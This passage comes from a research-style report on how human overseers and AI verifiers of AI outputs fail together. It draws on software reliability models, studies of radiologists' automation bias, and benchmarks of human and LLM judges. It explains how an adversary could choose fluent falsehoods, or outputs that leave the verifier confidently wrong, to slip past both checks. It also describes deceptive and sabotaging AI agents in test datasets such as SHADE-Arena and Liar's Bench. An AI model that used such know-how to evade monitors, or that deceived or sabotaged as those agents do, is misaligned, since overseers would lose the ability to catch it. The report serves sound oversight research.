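Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but cites a 2025 study by Tsui as evidence of the underlying problem. Tsui found that 14 open models left an average of 64.5% of their own errors uncorrected when they checked themselves, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. Han therefore recommends testing a verifier on errors made by the model it will check.

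*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a test of independence for AI systems that write and review software. The test divides the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the verifier is especially likely to miss that builder's mistakes. Ghanem expects high ratios when the two share a model or training data, since a mistake that looked plausible during writing will often look plausible again in review.

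### When an adversary chooses the outputs

The 4.1% rate in the example depends on the mix of bad outputs. An adversary who sends only fluent falsehoods gets 36% of them past both checks, nearly nine times that rate. Even if only half the outputs are fluent falsehoods and the rest are the other two kinds in their usual proportions, about 18% get through.

The model suggests that a correlation measured on ordinary errors can understate the risk from an adversary, though this is an inference that neither Eckhardt and Lee nor Littlewood and Miller set out to prove. With ordinary errors, the chance that both checks fail is the average of θH(x)θM(x) over all bad outputs. An adversary who can choose any bad output can pick the one that both checks are most likely to miss, which raises that chance from the average to the product's maximum.

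Measuring the correlation again on the adversary's outputs might not reveal the problem, because φ is zero among fluent falsehoods alone.

The adversary's best choice depends on whose verdicts it can observe. If it sees only the AI verifier's, it will prefer the AI-only weak spots, which pass that check 65% of the time, compared with 60% for fluent falsehoods. The human overseer then catches most of the attempts that use those weak spots, and only 3.25% pass both checks, below the ordinary rate. An adversary that learns from both verdicts will choose fluent falsehoods. So a search against the AI verifier alone need not lead to joint failure, unless the features that fool the model also fool people.

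Dividing bad outputs into three kinds can also hide variation within each kind. Suppose that half of the fluent falsehoods fool each check 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average for each check is still 60%, but the rate at which both checks are fooled rises from 36% to 45%. An adversary who can tell the two halves apart can use only the first half and fool both checks 81% of the time.

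Ordinary testing may miss such a region completely. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 test cases without failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 cases. This applies only if the test cases resemble those that occur in use. Suppose a person and a model both always accept a kind of bad output that makes up one in 10,000 ordinary cases. A test of 4,600 ordinary cases has a 63% chance of including no examples of it.

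Real adversaries are more limited than the worst case assumes. They may not know which outputs the checks are likely to misjudge, and may have few chances to experiment. An output must also serve the adversary's purpose, so the falsehood most likely to fool both checks may be useless to it. The largest value of θHθM is therefore a ceiling, and how close an adversary gets to it depends on what it knows, how freely it can choose outputs and how many attempts it has.

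### Diversity against intelligent attackers

Computer security is a useful comparison because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the covariance formula to pairs of intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers or networks for signs of attack. In their version, x is an attack and θA(x) and θB(x) are the probabilities that each system misses it. They point out that the two best detectors do not necessarily make the best pair, because the pair's performance also depends on which attacks each one misses.

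Much of their reasoning supports the inference about adversaries. They note that attackers control the mix of attacks, and they recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack instead of on an average mix. If at least one detector has a constant miss rate within a type, the covariance within that type is zero, so the two rates can be multiplied. The calculation for fluent falsehoods relies on this condition.

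Littlewood and Strigini treat attacks as random from the defender's point of view, rather than assuming the worst case, because the defender doesn't know what will come next. They note that attackers are uncertain about the system too. They think past data may be a reasonable guide to vandalism by large numbers of people, but is almost useless for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. By the same reasoning, an average over past attempts may be adequate when many people try familiar tricks on an AI system, but it is a poor guide to a training process that can adjust its outputs over thousands of rounds of feedback.

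Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether a second copy of a defence hinders an attacker who can defeat the first depends on the attack. They are answering a common objection in security, that such an attacker will have no trouble with the copy. Their example is the 13 root servers of the internet's domain name system. Guessing a separate password for each server takes 13 times the effort of guessing one, but if all the servers have the same software defect, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. A fluent falsehood is like an attack on the shared defect, because the same work defeats both the human and the AI check. An adversary who needs one trick for the person and another for the model has more to do, although a single output can contain both tricks.

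They also distinguish three ways to make defences fail on different attacks. Separation keeps the defences from influencing each other, for example by running them on different computers. Forced diversity requires them to work differently. Tailored diversity goes further and makes each defence especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Pairing a person with an AI verifier already involves some forced diversity, but tailoring it would require knowing which bad outputs people tend to accept and choosing a verifier that is good at catching them.

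Suppose, using the invented figures, that a developer can make only one of two improvements to the AI verifier. The first lowers its acceptance rate on the AI-only weak spots from 65% to 5%, and the second lowers its rate on fluent falsehoods from 60% to 30%.

| | Original verifier | AI-only weak spots fixed | Fluent falsehoods halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verifier's overall false acceptance rate | 16.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
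| Joint failure on ordinary bad outputs | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Joint failure if an adversary sends only fluent falsehoods | 36% | 36% | 18% |
| Error correlation φ on ordinary bad outputs | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A developer who judged the verifier in isolation would choose the first improvement, which does nothing against this adversary. That improvement also raises φ, because it removes errors that the verifier made and people did not.

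### A checker that may be perfect

Both models require engineers to estimate a covariance, which is very hard to do. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to avoid estimating it when one of the two checks is simple enough that it might never fail.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Regulators required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

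Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

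The multiplication is valid here, although multiplying two failure rates is not. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which makes B more likely to fail on it too. But the difficulty of a demand doesn't affect whether B's design contains a fault, because that was determined when the engineers built B.

In practice, engineers don't know pA or pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that they misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that some shared problem defeats the whole system. The bound becomes

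C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

Their illustrative values are 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB, which give a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000. Half of this comes from C, the contribution from shared misunderstandings. Improving either channel cannot bring the total below C.

The argument is also useful against adversaries, although Littlewood and Rushby were not considering them. A perfect checker has no weak region for an adversary to find, whatever mix of inputs it receives. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a checker is imperfect, and an adversary can fool the human overseer every time. Leaving aside problems the overseer and checker share, the bound on joint failure is still 1%. This is the chance that the checker has a flaw, not the share of attacks that succeed. If there is a flaw, an adversary who finds it may succeed every time.

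Most AI verifiers can't support a claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in final testing destroys such a claim, and LLM judges and reward models make mistakes routinely. A better candidate is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. For instance, an AI system might write a proof that its code never sends a payment twice, and the checker would verify each step. As long as the checker is sound, the proof can be long and hard for a person to follow, and its author doesn't have to be trustworthy.

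The argument applies only if the checker has no faults that would let it accept an invalid proof, and the proof concerns the code that will actually run rather than a simplified model of it. The hardest requirement is that the specification, the formal statement of what the code must do, matches what people need. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof of correctness because a program can fully satisfy a flawed specification and still do the wrong thing.

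They give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitoring system on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. As designed, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor met its specification would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the specification.

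A proof checker therefore shifts much of the human overseer's work from judging the output to judging the specification. Ghanem similarly argues that formal verification restores independence only for the kinds of fault it covers, and that people should keep authority over what the specification requires. An AI system may prove something slightly different from what the person wanted. If the person doesn't notice, the checker will accept a valid proof and the person will approve the wrong program. Many outputs also have no formal specification. For example, a proof checker cannot determine whether a persuasive account of a historical event is true.

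## Radiologists reading mammograms with computer prompts

The formula for a human overseer and an AI verifier assumed that the person judges without seeing the verifier's verdict. In breast screening, radiologists often see that verdict. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

The radiologist and the software both check a mammogram rather than an AI output. A cancer corresponds to a bad output, and joint false acceptance occurs when the software fails to mark the cancer and the radiologist does not recall the patient. Nobody is trying to deceive either of them. If they miss the same cancers more often than chance predicts, either the images are hard for both or the software has influenced the radiologist.

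### A model that includes the machine's influence

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) treated the reader and the software as two redundant detectors. They began with the intended procedure, in which the reader examines the films, then looks at the software's marks and checks anything the reader had overlooked. A cancer then goes unnoticed only if both miss it, and the covariance formula for two different programs gives the probability that this happens.

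But they doubted that readers would keep to this procedure. A reader might, perhaps unconsciously, judge a shadow differently depending on whether the software had marked it. Their second model therefore allows the reader's chance of missing cancer x to depend on whether the tool found it. If θM(x) is the probability that the tool misses the cancer, then

P(reader misses) = E[θH(x | tool found it) + θM(x)·t(x)]

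where t(x) = θH(x | tool missed it) − θH(x | tool found it). If t(x) is 0, the reader does equally well whether the tool is right or wrong. If it is 1, the reader finds exactly what the tool finds.

In their illustrative example, 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult, and the reader misses 18.9% overall. If the tool missed only a tenth as many easy cancers as before, the reader would still miss 18.7% overall, because t(x) is just 0.04 for easy cancers. The same improvement on difficult cancers, where t(x) is 0.5, would lower the overall figure to 17.1%. Even with a perfect tool, the reader would miss 16.6%, since readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the tool has marked.

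A high t(x) does not prove that the tool influenced anyone. A group of similar-looking cancers may include some that are harder than others, and both the tool and the reader will tend to miss the harder ones. To separate influence from difficulty, we need θH(x), the reader's chance of missing the same cancer without the tool. The joint miss rate then has three parts:

FA = E[θM]·E[θH] + Cov(θM, θH) + E[θM(x)·(θH(x | tool missed it) − θH(x))]

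The rate at which the radiologist and the tool both err has three parts. The first is the rate expected if their errors were independent. The second comes from cases that are difficult for both, and the third comes from showing the radiologist the tool's output.

### Shared difficulty without any influence

A Norwegian study gives an idea of the first two parts. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran modern AI software on old mammograms, so it could not have affected the original readings. Two radiologists had read each mammogram independently. Of 7,789 cancers, screening missed 1,812, which were found later, and the software, set to flag the most suspicious 10% of examinations, missed 1,551.

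In the published counts, the radiologists and the software both missed 1,120 cancers, about three times the 361 expected if their misses were independent (φ = 0.58). These figures probably overstate the weakness they share, because some of the tumours may have been invisible or not yet present at screening.

People and software also miss some different cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 cancers on which people and software had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the software missed and 21 mm for those people missed. Because the researchers selected cases of disagreement, we cannot use their results to estimate how often both fail.

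### What readers do when the tool misses a cancer

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong areas in 11 and nothing in 9. Twenty readers who saw the tool's output recalled 52% of the cancers. The researchers suspected the cancers might simply be hard to detect, so they asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the tool. These readers recalled 68%.

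| Tool's output | Cancers | Recalled by readers without the tool | Recalled by readers with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

These results can be used to roughly estimate all three parts of the joint miss rate. If errors were independent, an average reader would miss about 6.4 of the 20 cancers that the tool missed. Readers without the tool missed an average of 8.6, and readers with it missed 12.3. Shared difficulty therefore added about two joint misses, and seeing the tool's output added nearly four. These proportions apply only to this test set, which the researchers had filled with cases the tool had failed on.

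Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the tool also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, and fewer healthy patients. Neither difference was statistically significant overall, but this group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which could explain some, though probably not all, of the 25-point gap on cancers with no marks. Six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 73% of cancers unaided and 61% with the tool.

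The readers with the tool had all used it in an earlier trial, where they had good reason to find an unmarked case fairly reassuring. Each set of 60 cases in that trial had 7 to 13 unmarked cases, and only one or two of those were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had no warning that the absence of marks had become much less reliable. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

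Automation bias could lead readers to search an unmarked film less carefully, or to dismiss something doubtful they noticed because the computer didn't mark it.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten experienced British readers as they examined 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a current commercial system. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers recalled, fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it.

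Using the same readers twice avoids the main weakness of the 2004 comparison. However, the reading with AI always came second, and readers also became less likely to recall healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly flagged, so part of the fall may reflect a general reluctance to recall. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers had little experience with AI. The result may therefore not apply to people who use it every day.

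### Experience and skill

Experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to familiarise the radiologists with the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they were right 20%, 25% and 46% of the time respectively. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these gaps correspond to t(x) in the model. They do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have without one.

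On difficult cases, computer prompts may still do the most harm to the most skilled readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the earlier trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. In that trial, 50 readers had each read 180 cases with and without the tool, and the original analysis had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis found that, with the tool, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six most skilled recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers.

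The tool marked 82% of the easy cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. It was therefore most likely to miss the cancers that only a skilled reader might find.

This finding is tentative. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the data, and identified the six best readers by their performance without the tool. On the difficult cancers, these six fell from 40% to roughly 26%, close to the 29% that the other readers achieved unaided. Some of the six may have been lucky in the unaided round. The researchers argue against this because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but luck is hard to rule out with only six readers.

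### The Swedish screening trial

In ordinary screening, AI support appears to help. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, the plan was for the software to score each examination from 1 to 10 and mark suspicious areas. Two radiologists would read examinations that scored 10, and one would read the rest.

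Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women who were not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The evidence that AI prevented misses is weaker. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combined with the sensitivity figures, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so the higher sensitivity came mostly from the 76 extra detections, not the 11 fewer misses. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two-year follow-up or never caused symptoms.

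The trial compared whole screening systems, so its results cannot show whether radiologists became less likely to catch cancers the software missed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms. That will let them compare readers with and without AI on examinations the software rates as low risk.

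### Better detection with more joint misses

A radiologist and a tool can together find more cancers even if the radiologist becomes worse at catching those the tool misses, because the tool finds many more cancers than it misses. The figures below are invented, but their totals are close to the Swedish sensitivities. For simplicity, they compare one radiologist with and without the tool.

| Of 1,000 cancers | Tool finds (850) | Tool misses (150) | All |
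|---|---|---|---|
| Reader recalls without the tool | 680 | 60 | 740 |
| Reader recalls with the tool | 765 | 40 | 805 |
| Reader misses without the tool | 170 | 90 | 260 |
| Reader misses with the tool | 85 | 110 | 195 |

The reader recalls 65 more cancers with the tool, but joint misses rise from 90 to 110. In general, if the tool misses a share m of cancers, the reader does better with it when

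(1 − m) × (gain on cancers the tool finds) > m × (loss on cancers the tool misses)

Suppose the gain is 10 percentage points and the loss is 32, as Taib and colleagues measured for the loss. The reader then benefits if the tool misses fewer than about 24% of cancers, but it missed 35% in their test set.

The benefit therefore depends on the mix of cases. If every cancer were of the kind the tool misses, the reader in the table would find 27% with the tool and 40% without it. A common adversary could produce such a mix by choosing outputs that the AI verifier accepts, whereas tumours are not selected to evade the tool.

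The benefit also depends on the reader having the final say. If a correct mark from the tool were enough to recall a patient, the tool alone would lead to the recall of 850 cancers, and the reader would matter only for the other 150. Showing the reader the tool's output would then lower the total number of cancers recalled from 910 to 890.

The same is true when a human overseer and an AI verifier each have a veto. The verifier already stops everything it rejects, so showing its verdict to the person stops more bad outputs only if it makes the person more suspicious of what the verifier accepts. In these experiments, readers appeared to become less suspicious.

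### Keeping the two readings separate

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Pesapane advises colleagues to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. Alberdi and colleagues gave their readers a similar instruction, but nothing forced them to follow it. A system could enforce this order by hiding the computer's marks until the reader has recorded a verdict.

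Other people's opinions can create dependence as well. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human one. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

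*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Radiologists tended to discount the AI in these discussions. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled from the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% from the other group. Separate readings kept the AI from influencing the radiologists' first verdicts, but the group could still overrule it when it was right.

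## Human and AI judges on the same safety-oversight tasks

Reading mammograms is one narrow task, whereas people who oversee AI systems may have to judge factual claims, plans, conversations or an AI agent's actions. Shi and colleagues gave 416 people a set of 3,957 items covering these kinds of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the same items. In the main comparison, the people saw no AI advice.

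### Where people and models were both wrong

For each item, the human committee's verdict was the most common answer among three people, and each model's verdict was its most common answer across five attempts. The committee was right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they were often right on different items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
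| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of items instead of 22.0%.

Gemini overlapped with Sonnet even more than the committee did. On the items that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, φ was 0.60 between the two models, compared with 0.41 between the committee and a model. The committee and Gemini were almost equally accurate on these items (64.6% and 64.9%), but the committee was right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with only 24% for Gemini.

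The overlap varied widely between datasets. The last three columns below follow from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues published for the committee and Sonnet on the held-out items.

| Dataset | What the judge decides | Deceptive material | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | No | 16.3% | 7.9% | 0.42 |
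| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | No | 29.6% | 25.1% | 0.18 |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | No, but some tasks are dangerous | 11.7% | 3.3% | 0.56 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive | Yes | 38.5% | 28.4% | 0.41 |
| BBEH-Safety | Answers to logic puzzles and questions about humour, sarcasm and causes | No | 39.5% | 30.5% | 0.37 |
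| FACTS | Answers to factual questions that require a search | No | 8.8% | 3.7% | 0.33 |
| Diff-Aware | When law or medicine treats groups differently | No | 8.6% | 9.6% | −0.06 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | Yes | 15.1% | 12.1% | 0.13 |

SafeAgent has one of the lowest rates of joint error but the highest φ. The figures for Diff-Aware and SHADE-Arena are imprecise because they come from only 58 and 106 items.

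These error rates are probably higher than those of most checks in real use. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and dropped one test of detecting backdoors in code because the model scored 96%. The raters were paid online workers, not experts. Only SafeAgent's instructions clearly ruled out outside help. Any rater who consulted a chatbot would have made the human errors look more like the models'.

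### Unsafe plans and deceptive messages

When both judges get an item wrong, the error may be a joint false acceptance, but they may also have given different wrong answers or both rejected something harmless. The SafeAgent and Liar's Bench results show why this distinction matters.

Among SafeAgent tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the committee refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the committee accepted. Adding a human veto to Sonnet's decisions would have stopped those 48 unsafe tasks, but it would also have blocked 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. That is a good tradeoff in a safety test, but it would be less favorable in a real household, where unsafe tasks are presumably much rarer.

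In one part of Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent receives an insider tip and then reports to its manager. Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that the committee missed, and the committee caught none that Sonnet missed, so adding a human veto would have stopped no further deception. The committee did better on honest reports, clearing 31 that Sonnet had wrongly flagged, while Sonnet cleared two that the committee had wrongly flagged. Some of the 12.7% of items on which only the committee was right are therefore corrected false alarms, which are useful but don't protect against deception.

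In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an ordinary office task with instructions to secretly pursue a harmful one as well. The low correlation (φ) between human and Sonnet errors suggests that the two have few weaknesses in common, but it is based on 16 joint errors, when about 13 would be expected if the errors were independent. Some labels are also doubtful. Shi and colleagues found that one transcript labeled "not suspicious" did contain a data leak, apparently because the labels record whether the sabotage succeeded.

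*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a larger share of deceptive material, 306 of the 1,586 items in its main comparison. These items came from SHADE-Arena and two Google DeepMind experiments. In Web of Lies, a dishonest assistant defended wrong answers to factual questions. In Hidden Agenda, a supposed tutor steered the user towards an unsafe action, such as opening a suspicious link.

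Xu and colleagues labelled a conversation from these two experiments as deceptive only if the user had abandoned a correct answer, lost much of their confidence in it, or done what the assistant wanted. Every conversation labelled deceptive had therefore already fooled one person. Other people read the transcripts and judged whether the assistant was suspicious. Their majority verdict was right on 73% of Web of Lies items and 83% of Hidden Agenda items, while GPT-5-mini was right on 82% of each.

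Deception seems easier to spot when someone has asked you to look for it. But these scores are less impressive than they look, because about two thirds of the conversations were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have scored about 65%. GPT-4o-mini also wrote most of each harmless Hidden Agenda conversation, and differences in style may have revealed that some were harmless.

People and the model tended to notice different things. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at recognising social manipulation, and the model was better at recognising technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model found sabotage within routine operations. An adversary facing both would do best with a deception that is neither socially odd nor technically suspicious. None of these datasets tests that, because nobody selected or optimised the material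 to fool both a person and a model.

GPT-5-mini was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of all items, compared with 12.7% for Sonnet in the later study. The share was smaller because people in the earlier study were much less accurate than the model (49.9% against 68.9%), not because their errors overlapped more with the model's. The published figures imply a φ of roughly 0.3 between human and model errors, which is lower than in the later study.

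### What happened when people had AI help

Shi and colleagues also collected verdicts from people helped by a model. In one condition, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Sonnet's suggestions: without → with | Gemini's subtasks: without → with |
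|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Committee accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% → 27.6% | 23.4% → 28.6% |
| φ between committee and model | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.68 |

The last two rows follow from the first two and from each model's accuracy. Overall accuracy barely changed because the committee did better where the model was right (by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points) and much worse where the model was wrong. With help, the committee's errors resembled the model's at least as closely as a second model's errors did.

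On SafeAgent's detailed unsafe plans, the committee wrongly accepted 10.3% without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's suggestions and 15.1% with Gemini's subtasks.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On SafeAgent, all the unassisted verdicts came from only 11 people. Still, the fall was large with both kinds of help, and it fits the automation bias that radiologists showed when using computer prompts.

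People often seem to have accepted what the model gave them. On Liar's Bench, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one. Nobody could see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the reasons it gave may have persuaded them. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so most people had nothing to do but review its answers.

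In one Liar's Bench conversation, an assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet argued in its suggestions that the second statement was truthful, and two of the three people who saw the suggestions agreed. Sonnet had misread the conversation and argued plausibly for its mistaken reading, though it had no instructions to mislead anyone.

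Xu and colleagues found a milder effect. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, so its errors did not make them worse, though the 5-point gain could easily be chance. The test covered only 122 items, all with low model confidence, and people may defer more when a model makes a confident case.

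In that study, splitting up the task produced no correct final answers on the 17 deception items. GPT-5-mini divided a conversation into questions about its topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Another option is to show people the evidence without the model's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from ordinary Gemini answers, which contained factual mistakes but no deliberate deception. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

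When those people could also see the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies they judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. Evidence alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, whereas adding its verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. But as the raters gained practice, evidence stopped helping, and help that steered them towards a verdict became harmful.

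The AI system still chooses which evidence the person sees. If a planted web page misleads the fact-checker, the same page may well mislead the person. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

### When combining judgements helps

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues present a mathematical model that combines a person's confidence with an AI system's. They use it to work out when a human–AI pair beats two people or two AI systems. The pair's errors must not be too strongly correlated, and how much correlation is acceptable depends on the difference in accuracy between the person and the AI.

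A simple case shows why. Suppose two judges estimate the same quantity, with typical errors σ1 and σ2, where σ1 is the smaller, and a correlation r between their errors. Giving the second judge some positive weight improves on the first judge alone only if

r < σ1/σ2

If the second judge's errors are typically twice as large as the first's, adding the second judge helps only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If both are equally accurate, any correlation below 1 allows some improvement.

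This assumes that we know how good each judge is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI forecast without knowing its accuracy. Let δ be the smallest plausible covariance between the AI forecast and the truth, and γ the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors. In their basic model, a guaranteed improvement is possible only if

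γ < δ × Var(human forecast | truth) / Var(human forecast)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less, and any AI forecast with some minimum relation to the truth will help. If their errors are positively correlated, the AI forecast has to be more informative, or the person less accurate, for the forecast to help.

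Byun and Wilder found positive correlations in both datasets they examined, 0.22 for predictions of social science results and 0.96 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. These figures compare the size and direction of forecasting errors, so they aren't comparable with φ. The ForecastBench figure is also hard to interpret because the mean squared errors were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, whereas answering "50%" every time would give an error of at most 0.25. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view roughly halved the ForecastBench correlation and made the social science one negative, but other prompts had little effect.

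These conditions concern overall accuracy. A veto can lower joint false acceptance even when the conditions aren't met, but it also rejects more good outputs.

Many systems avoid that cost by sending people only the cases where the model seems unsure. This worked for Jain and colleagues but added just 0.4 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and judges. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone.

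The rules for choosing between the judges did worst on the safety datasets. On SafeAgent, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, several different rules all missed the same 59% of useful human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other datasets. On unsafe SafeAgent tasks, for example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the committee judged correctly. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception datasets was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

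An adversary could exploit this by producing an output that makes the AI verifier confidently wrong. The output would never reach a person, so the adversary would have to fool only the verifier.

### A second model from another family

A second model is cheaper than a person, but two models often give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues report that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this on 9.2% of questions in one large collection of test results and 17.7% in another. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is closer to the truth than the others.

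In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine LLM judges mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy.

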